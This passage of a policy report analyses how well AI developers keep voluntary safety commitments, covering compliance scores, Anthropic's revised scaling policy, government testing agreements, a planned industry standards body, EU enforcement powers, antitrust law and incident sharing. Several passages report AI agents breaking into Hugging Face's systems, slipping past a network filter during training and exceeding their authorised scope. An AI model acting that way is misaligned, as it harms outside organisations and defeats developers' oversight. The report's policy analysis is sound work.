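| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 companies |
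| Help citizens understand AI | None |

The 92% figure is somewhat inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got most of those points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. All six had also signed in July 2023, so early signing might explain their scores equally well. But Inflection signed in July too without joining the forum, and it scored only 37%, much like the companies that signed in September. This makes early signing a less likely explanation, though Inflection is only one case. The forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. Its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to carry out safety work and write about it.

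A company can score 0 and still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights, so the low score for security could reflect secrecy as much as neglect.

Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the low score on rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, because these programmes work only if outsiders know about them. Half of the companies scored zero, which is probably the study's best evidence that companies failed to do what they had promised.

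Some points may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also got credit for things they would probably have done anyway, such as reporting their models' capabilities, which all 16 did and which helps to sell the models.

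### Safety frameworks and safety grades

Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework, so that part of the Seoul commitments is easier to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers, seven of which signed in Seoul. By June 2026, two years after signing, five of the seven had published a framework.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Overall safety grade |
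|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

The grades in the last column cover more than whether companies kept their promises. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms. They graded each company in each area against an absolute standard and chose how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the areas. The companies' scores ranged from 0.33 to 2.66, with an average of about 1.3, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

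DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F, but only Mistral had promised to publish a framework. A low grade can therefore mean either that a company broke a promise or that it never made one. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, in which OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had higher grades and Meta had a lower one. The institute has since added two indicators and a new reviewer, so small changes in grades are weak evidence about companies' behaviour.

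The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies report. It is also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because these companies leave customers to decide which safety controls to add. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and four of the nine companies did not.

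A company can keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing a weak one that commits it to little. The reviewers found that few frameworks set numerical thresholds for when a company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and xAI's framework does not specify who makes the decisions. Outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken such a framework.

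### How Anthropic revised its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards a model would need at each. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI.

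The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for some of its models, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

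Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that tests cannot reliably show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

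Secondly, governments have acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped and have put more emphasis on competitiveness and growth. Thirdly, a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

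These reasons stem from the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. The policy does not commit Anthropic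 to delay if even one competitor has such a model, or soon will, and has not contained the risk.

Anthropic also added obligations to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances, and to commission a yearly check on whether it has followed the policy's procedures. It revised the policy four more times by July 2026. One of those revisions made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026).

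The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were much more critical. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own commitments to pause, and they feared a race to the bottom if each company could relax its standards because others had.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, defends the change on the grounds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to keep them.

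### Conditional promises and opportunism

A promise that depends on what rivals do is different from opportunism. In the earlier game between two companies, an opportunist cuts corners while its rival is careful, in order to earn 14. A company with a conditional promise accepts 10 by being careful when its rival is, and cuts corners only to avoid the loss of 6 from being careful alone. In Han and colleagues' race, commitments worked because of a conditional strategy of this kind.

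Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional more than two years after announcing it. Some people may have relied on the promise by then, which would bring the change closer to opportunism. For example, a legislator who had accepted a weak law because the leading companies promised to pause would have good reason to feel cheated. In Anthropic's favour, it had warned that it might revise the policy, it announced the change openly, and it made the change before reaching the higher levels of capability.

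In the Seoul commitments, as Total Telecom summarises them, companies promised not to develop or deploy models with risks they cannot mitigate, with no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. A company that continued with such a model because its competitors were doing so would seem to break that promise, even if its own policy allowed it.

It can also be hard to tell whether the condition of a conditional promise has been met. Anthropic decides whether its competitors are careful enough, and it acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to be sure. A company that wanted to continue could say it was not convinced that its competitors were careful enough. Even honest companies might fail to stop. Suppose each of four developers would pause if it were satisfied that the other three were careful, and each has an independent 80% chance of being satisfied. The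 chance that all four would pause is 41% (0.8⁴).

An outside body that every developer trusted could improve those odds by checking each developer. Similarly, Anthropic's policy says the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is adequate.

### Restraint that cost something

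Developers have sometimes accepted financial losses to limit how their models are used. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

The training pauses of August and September 2026 are closer to what the original scaling policies were meant to produce. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several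 weeks.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

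These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes give up time in a close race without an authority forcing it to. But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and what would count as safe enough to resume, so the pauses are better evidence of restraint than of promise-keeping. Both companies also had selfish reasons to stop, since a developer that cannot control its own agents risks damage to its systems, lawsuits and new regulation. In Han and colleagues' model, players behave safely without any help when the danger to themselves is high enough. The pauses are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the harm fell mainly on other people.

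### What the records imply about the probability of opportunism

Wang and colleagues' average score of 53% depends partly on how much public evidence companies left of the promises they kept, so it should not be read as a 47% probability of opportunism. If companies left public evidence of 60% of the promises they kept, and never got credit for one they had broken, a score of 53% would mean that they had kept about 88% of their promises. If they left evidence of every promise they kept, the same score would mean they had kept 53%. Any credit for broken promises would make the true figure lower in both cases.

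The Seoul commitment to publish a framework gives a cleaner estimate. Two of seven signatories, or 29%, had clearly not published one. That is close to the invented 30%, but seven companies are far too few to rely on. Even if they were a random sample of developers, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 71%. The two companies may also have had reasons other than opportunism, such as a lack of staff or a belief that their models were not dangerous enough to need a framework.

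An average over many promises also hides differences between easy and demanding ones. Every company described what its models could do, but only one showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats. Opportunism matters most when a promise is demanding and breaking it would do great damage, so the average probably understates how likely opportunism is in those cases.

Revisions make the record look better because a company can change a promise instead of breaking it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, and that insiders stealing a model added little to the risks the standard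 was meant to address. Both changes may well have been sensible, but anyone who compares Anthropic's conduct only with the latest version of its policy will miss them.

The most important promise, to pause, has hardly been tested. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause before it faced the situation that worried it, in which it would have to stop while less careful rivals went ahead, so we cannot tell whether it would have kept its word. We also cannot tell from these voluntary schemes how much less often developers would break their promises if an institution could punish them.

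Better-written promises would make opportunism easier to measure. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal, state what evidence would show that a company had met it, and apply only to companies for which the commitment makes sense. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making their commitments on what they have done about each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

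## Shared evaluation: testing agreements, an industry standards body and legal powers

Wang and colleagues had to judge the companies by what the companies chose to publish. When an outsider tests a model, the evidence no longer comes only from the developer. But the developer has to give the tester access to a valuable product, often before release, and the tester may be a rival or a government with its own plans.

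### What developers gain and what they risk

Some tests cost much more to design than to run. Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs $4 million to design a good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and $200,000 to run it on one model. Five developers that each designed their own test would spend $21 million in total. If they shared one test, they would spend $5 million, saving $16 million, or an average of $3.2 million each.

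Governments can contribute knowledge that companies cannot buy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part.

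An outside tester can also keep its questions secret from every developer. Models often do well on widely available tests because they have learned from them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI partly to avoid this problem. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which generally scored about 50%, with the best reaching about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The results can be compared because every model faced the same questions, which would not be the case if each developer had written its own test.

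Developers would save more if one assessment satisfied several customers and governments. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia, a project that plans to write common specifications so that outside assessors can produce "more reusable evidence".

Sharing a test also carries risks, because a tester needs much more access than a customer gets. Developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. A thief who obtained that access could use the model to cause harm, and detailed results could reach a rival. Suppose that a leak would cost a developer in the example $100 million. If the chance of a leak is 5%, the expected cost is $5 million, which is more than the $3.2 million the developer saves by sharing, so it will design its own test. If the chance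 is 2%, the expected cost falls to $2 million and the developer will share.

If a new product would earn $100 million a month, delaying it for a thirty-day review costs the developer many times what it saves on test design. Saving money therefore cannot be the main reason for a leading developer to accept such a review. It must expect a larger benefit, such as a lower risk of disaster or protection from stricter rules.

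A bad test result may embarrass a developer, delay its launch and help people who want to sue it, but it may also let the developer fix a fault before anyone exploits it. Whether the harm to the developer outweighs the benefit depends on who sees the result and when, so the terms of access and publication can matter as much as the test itself.

### Tests between rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Both relaxed some of their models' safeguards to allow the tests. In OpenAI's tests of whether models make up facts, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas OpenAI's models answered more of them and got more wrong. A developer that tests only its own models could easily overlook this trade-off.

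Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the exercise covered only publicly available models. He suggests that the companies may have feared attention from competition regulators if they shared unreleased ones. Commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well, because a rival that tests an unreleased model learns what is coming and how good it is. The companies revealed little that a rival could not have bought, but they gave up the chance to find faults before release.

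An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), argues that direct work between two developers allows deeper exchanges of expertise and firmer commitments than an industry forum does. It would also give each developer a stake in the other's safety.

Testing in pairs becomes unwieldy as the number of developers grows. Five developers form ten pairs, each with its own terms to negotiate, and they would need 20 sets of tests for everyone to test everyone else. A rival may also exaggerate a fault to win customers, or overlook one in the hope that the other company will do the same. If the two disagree about whether a test was fair, nobody can settle the dispute.

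In March 2026, Felstead still cited the 2025 exercise as the example of such testing. The two companies later held talks with Google about a standing body.

### Voluntary agreements with government institutes

OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated the terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, but Meta did not. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allow it to test models after release.

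*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, created a second route to government testing. The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and developers take part voluntarily. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. The developer can then give the government access, under terms that protect the developer's secrets, for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".

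The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places the 30 days before a broader release. The reference to trusted partners is more specific, and would mean that the American government sees a model before friendly institutes abroad do. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its August deadline. The framework's tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

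Developers may learn little from these tests. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the assessments are secret, that the government will share results with developers only "as appropriate", and that the order sets no timetable for a response. A developer has few ways to challenge a decision to cover its model. Governments as well as developers could therefore act opportunistically, since a government could use its early access and tell the developer almost nothing in return.

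The public has also been learning less about how safely AI systems perform. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on this, and that Congress had been asking why since August. The centre also had no permanent director. The government hired and fired one within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

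CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If it did 20 evaluations a year and spent nothing on anything else, it would have $500,000 for each. In the example above, that would pay to run the biological weapons test twice but not to design it.

By October, the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics worry that officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

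A developer that declines to take part faces no legal penalty in either the United States or Britain, so an institute has little protection against losing access to models, as events in September 2026 showed. Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested models before their release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when Kelly wrote. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

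The institute could still test the public versions, as any customer could, but only after release and with the safeguards in place. If Politico's account is right, the companies had a voluntary understanding with one government but were under pressure from another that could do them much more harm, and they were not exploiting the arrangement. Lake's formula leaves out this kind of interference because it considers only how the partners might behave towards each other.

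In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute says it wants to help industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The institute also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during internal training and tests, so a review in the last month before release would have come too late to prevent this. To catch such problems, a tester would need access during training, when a leak would harm developers even more.

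### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis published his proposal for an American-led standards body on 14 July 2026. He said its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

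The companies at first wanted federal oversight of the body. According to Stan, that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The Chinese journalist 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

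The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called, on 12 September, for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

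Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to a single news outlet. They say that the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments;
- certify auditors.

Clearer commitments would address the vague wording that Wang and colleagues criticised, but nobody has said what the authority could do to a company that ignored its standards.

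The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. According to 李, some members think CAISI has too few resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add their own tests to CAISI's. The two bodies could divide the work by subject, with CAISI testing for weapons and the authority testing for more ordinary failures, but a model's hacking ability matters to both. Unless they agree on who tests first and whether they can share results, a developer might face two thirty-day reviews.

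Secrecy makes any division harder. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's examinations of brokers have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas tests of frontier models soon would. A body that the security agencies control too closely could become an arm of the intelligence services without those services' usual protections. But if the agencies stay out, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined, and the United States might first learn of them from an adversary.

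Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many developers that publish their models' weights are not expected to be evaluated in the first round, but could be later if their models reached a threshold that the authority would set.

The group has discussed candidates from both political parties to lead the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It has also considered Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, though it had not contacted everyone on its list. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. He would bring knowledge of both OpenAI and CAISI, but OpenAI's rivals might doubt his independence.

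The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. Despite the name, it is not yet clear whether it would be a self-regulatory body with sanctions or another forum, because nobody has settled who could compel a member or what a member would lose by leaving. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would help much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern.

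### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Union has gone further than any of these arrangements. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* says that the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has regulatory authority, unlike other public AI institutes.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Felstead notes in a 2025 paper that such duties can act as a "forcing function" for cooperation, since developers that must all run evaluations have more reason to agree on how to do them.

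Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents a developer has supplied are not enough to show that it is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or remove it from the European market.

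We know of no evaluation that the Commission has carried out under Article 92. The power may still have an effect, because developers may provide better documents voluntarily when they know that the Commission can otherwise demand access to the model. But using the power well requires experts, and the Commission has to compete with developers for the same small group of them. The Act also does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

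| | Test by a rival | American and British institutes | Planned standards authority | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When testing happens | After release, in the 2025 exercise | Before or after release | Before release | When documents are inadequate or a systemic risk needs investigating |
| Who decides whether to test | Both companies | The developer and the institute | Undecided | The Commission |
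| Who can publish the results | Each company | Varies, and some American results are secret | Undecided | The Commission, within rules on confidentiality |
| What happens if the developer refuses | Nothing | No legal penalty | Undecided | A fine, and possibly restrictions on the model |

### Would an industry body entrench its founders?

Unlike the Commission, the founders of the planned authority sell AI models. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

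Fixed costs lend his argument some support. A $5 million assessment would take 0.01% of the annual revenue of a company that earned $50 billion, but 5% of the revenue of one that earned $100 million. The founders could also choose tests that suited their own way of working. For example, a requirement to monitor every use of a model would be easy to meet for a company that runs its models on its own computers, but nearly impossible for one that publishes its weights.

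Supporters can reply that the plan starts with the most capable models, so the founders would bear most of the early cost and smaller companies would pay nothing until their models became much more powerful. Hassabis's argument for industry funding is also practical, as CAISI's budget shows.

But exemption from the tests is a poor substitute for a vote on them. If participation later becomes compulsory, as Hassabis wants, the founders may already have written most of the rules. The objection is therefore much stronger against a compulsory authority than a voluntary one. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the founders, but almost anyone who knows enough to make this complaint would have one too.

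The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that developers pay for shared test equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons. It does not want them to fund the writing of standards, and it would keep both providing the equipment and writing the standards separate from the testing.

A more open process already exists for writing standards. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to develop a framework for frontier AI by consensus. A group this broad is harder for three companies to dominate, though it will probably take longer to agree.

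Leaving Meta out of the first round creates the opposite problem. Like many participants in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, the founders might refuse to give the authority real power over themselves while a large competitor stayed outside. Compulsory membership would solve this, but it is what smaller companies fear most.

### Antitrust law as a governance cost

Antitrust law hinders cooperation even when it does not forbid it. Companies pay for legal advice and avoid useful activities that might bring a lawsuit. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows.

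Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

Joint tests of public models are probably among the legally safer activities, because competitors learn little about one another's plans. Sharing unreleased models or detailed results is riskier, since regulators worry when competitors exchange commercially sensitive information. Felstead's hardest case is a coordinated pause, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test tells the others, and all of them stop developing such models until they have dealt with the risk. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure, but a court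 could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output.

Promises to help a competitor can also cause difficulty. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A company can stop competing on its own, but to assist a rival it would probably need the rival's consent, and the arrangement might then count as an agreement between competitors.

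A standards authority faces more legal risk the more tightly its rules bind its members. If it only publishes its results, each developer still decides for itself whether to release a model. An agreement that no member will release a model that fails is a much better safeguard, but it also raises a much greater antitrust problem. The law therefore adds most to governance costs when members want to bind one another.

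Felstead's 2026 article surveys the main options for new legislation and regulatory guidance. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research. The Act also limits successful plaintiffs to actual damages, rather than the triple damages normally available in antitrust cases. It does not protect agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would make an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a particular risk, under a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review.

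The change in damages could decide whether cooperation is worthwhile. If the five developers that gain $16 million by sharing a test have a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit over $100 million in actual damages, tripled damages would give them an expected cost of $15 million and leave a gain of only $1 million. Without tripling, the expected cost would be $5 million and they would keep $11 million.

Congress could instead create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, like the one it created for cyber threats in 2015. Felstead also proposes a quicker remedy that needs no legislation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add explicit protection for safety research. Developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, though this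 would be more onerous.

It is hard to tell how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented. Felstead accepts that most safety work might survive a court challenge and that much of the deterrent effect comes from legal uncertainty. Companies that don't want to share anything can also use antitrust law as a respectable excuse. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning an authority without any new exemption, so the legal risk did not prevent them from at least holding talks. The White House's request that they agree on standards probably made a government lawsuit seem less likely, but it would not stop a competitor from suing.

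A broad antitrust exemption would also weaken protection for companies that a standards body treats unfairly. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a safety association's meeting with their own supporters to keep a rival plastic product out of an electrical code. The US Supreme Court ruled that the steel company that had appealed was not immune from antitrust liability. Cohere might one day need the same protection. An exemption that covered shared tests and warnings, but not decisions about which companies may sell their models, would preserve most of that protection.

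### What explains the move towards a standing body

Joint gains explain why developers would pool their tests, but not why the three companies wanted a new body with authority over developers. A shared test saves money and makes results comparable, and these gains grow as tests become harder to design. But the gains already existed in 2025, and developers could get many of them by giving CAISI more money and better access.

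The threat of regulation only partly explains what the companies did. They began by asking for federal oversight, which they would probably not have done just to avoid a regulator, unless they expected to shape that oversight. They also kept working after the draft order stalled, which should have weakened the threat but did not remove it. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that a White House task force announced in October had 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI, including on standards. Its recommendations would come in early 2027, about when the founders hope to launch, so they have a reason to be ready first.

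The risk of opportunism explains more. A developer that waits thirty days for a review loses a month to any rival that does not, and an agreement between two companies does not bind the others. This would account for the founders' early interest in federal oversight and for Hassabis's plan to make participation compulsory later. Hassabis published his proposal two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it on 16 July, so the attack cannot have been the proposal's original cause. According to 李, it made the matter more urgent.

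Governance costs help explain why the plan became weaker. Opposition from Meta and Nvidia made a public authority politically harder to establish, and the companies behind the plan settled for a private one with undefined powers.

An explanation based on power would also predict that leading companies ask for compulsory rules, which could hold back their competitors. The authority's terms should help show which explanation is better. If its fees rise with revenue, outsiders have real votes and it publishes bad results about its founders, fear of opportunism will look like the better explanation. If it sets tests that only the largest companies can afford, Gomez will have been largely right.

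## Incident sharing: what developers tell each other and governments

Even good pre-release tests miss some failures. When an AI agent escapes its test environment, the developer can learn how it happened, and other developers can use that knowledge to check their own systems. If the agent reached another organisation's computers, that organisation also needs to know. Until recently, the developer alone usually decided whether to tell any of them.

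### Why companies share too few warnings

A developer that sends a warning bears most of the costs. It has to pay lawyers to check the report, customers may leave, and anyone the incident harmed may sue. The report may also help an attacker, and that risk can last longer with AI agents than with ordinary software, where a company can fix a flaw before announcing it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that agent failures are often unpredictable behaviour, with "no fix to deploy".

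Most of the benefit of an incident report goes to others, because the sender already knows what happened. Mengesha describes the same imbalance in preparing for AI emergencies. Preparation benefits many people, but the burden falls on the companies that slow their development or pay for emergency staff, so each company does too little and hopes that others will do more. He adds that companies like to keep their plans vague to help them bargain with regulators and competitors. An incident report has a similar drawback for the sender, since it puts awkward facts on record.

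Suppose, with invented figures, that there are six developers and that each warning costs its sender $3 million and saves each of the other five $2 million. Each warning leaves the group $7 million better off but the sender $3 million worse off. If every developer sends one warning a year, each spends $3 million, saves $10 million through the others' warnings and ends up $7 million better off. A developer that keeps quiet while the others share gains the full $10 million.

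If the group catches a member hiding an incident, it could exclude that member for a year, which would cost the member $7 million. Hiding the incident saves $3 million, so members have a reason to share only if they think the chance of being caught is at least 43%. If confidentiality reduces the cost of a warning to $1 million, the required chance falls to 11%, because hiding saves less and exclusion costs more. A voluntary group can therefore achieve a lot by making sharing safer, even if it is poor at catching members who don't share.

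Mengesha looks to other fields for examples of shared protocols. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain signs of disease within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries do not have to settle what terms mean in the middle of an emergency. An AI equivalent would make warnings easier to interpret and give recipients less reason to ignore them.

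He would also reward companies that file good emergency plans in his proposed registry, for example with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. The registry could publish its scenarios but restrict access to the companies' plans. He thinks a small group could start with compatible procedures and expand later. He warns, however, that companies may file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out.

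### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has set up the main private channel for warnings between developers. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says applies only to members. There are six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers:

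- vulnerabilities, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission;
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's warning to improve its safeguards or design a test, but not to make its product more capable. A rival would find it hard to prove that a company had broken this rule. The forum says it has built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

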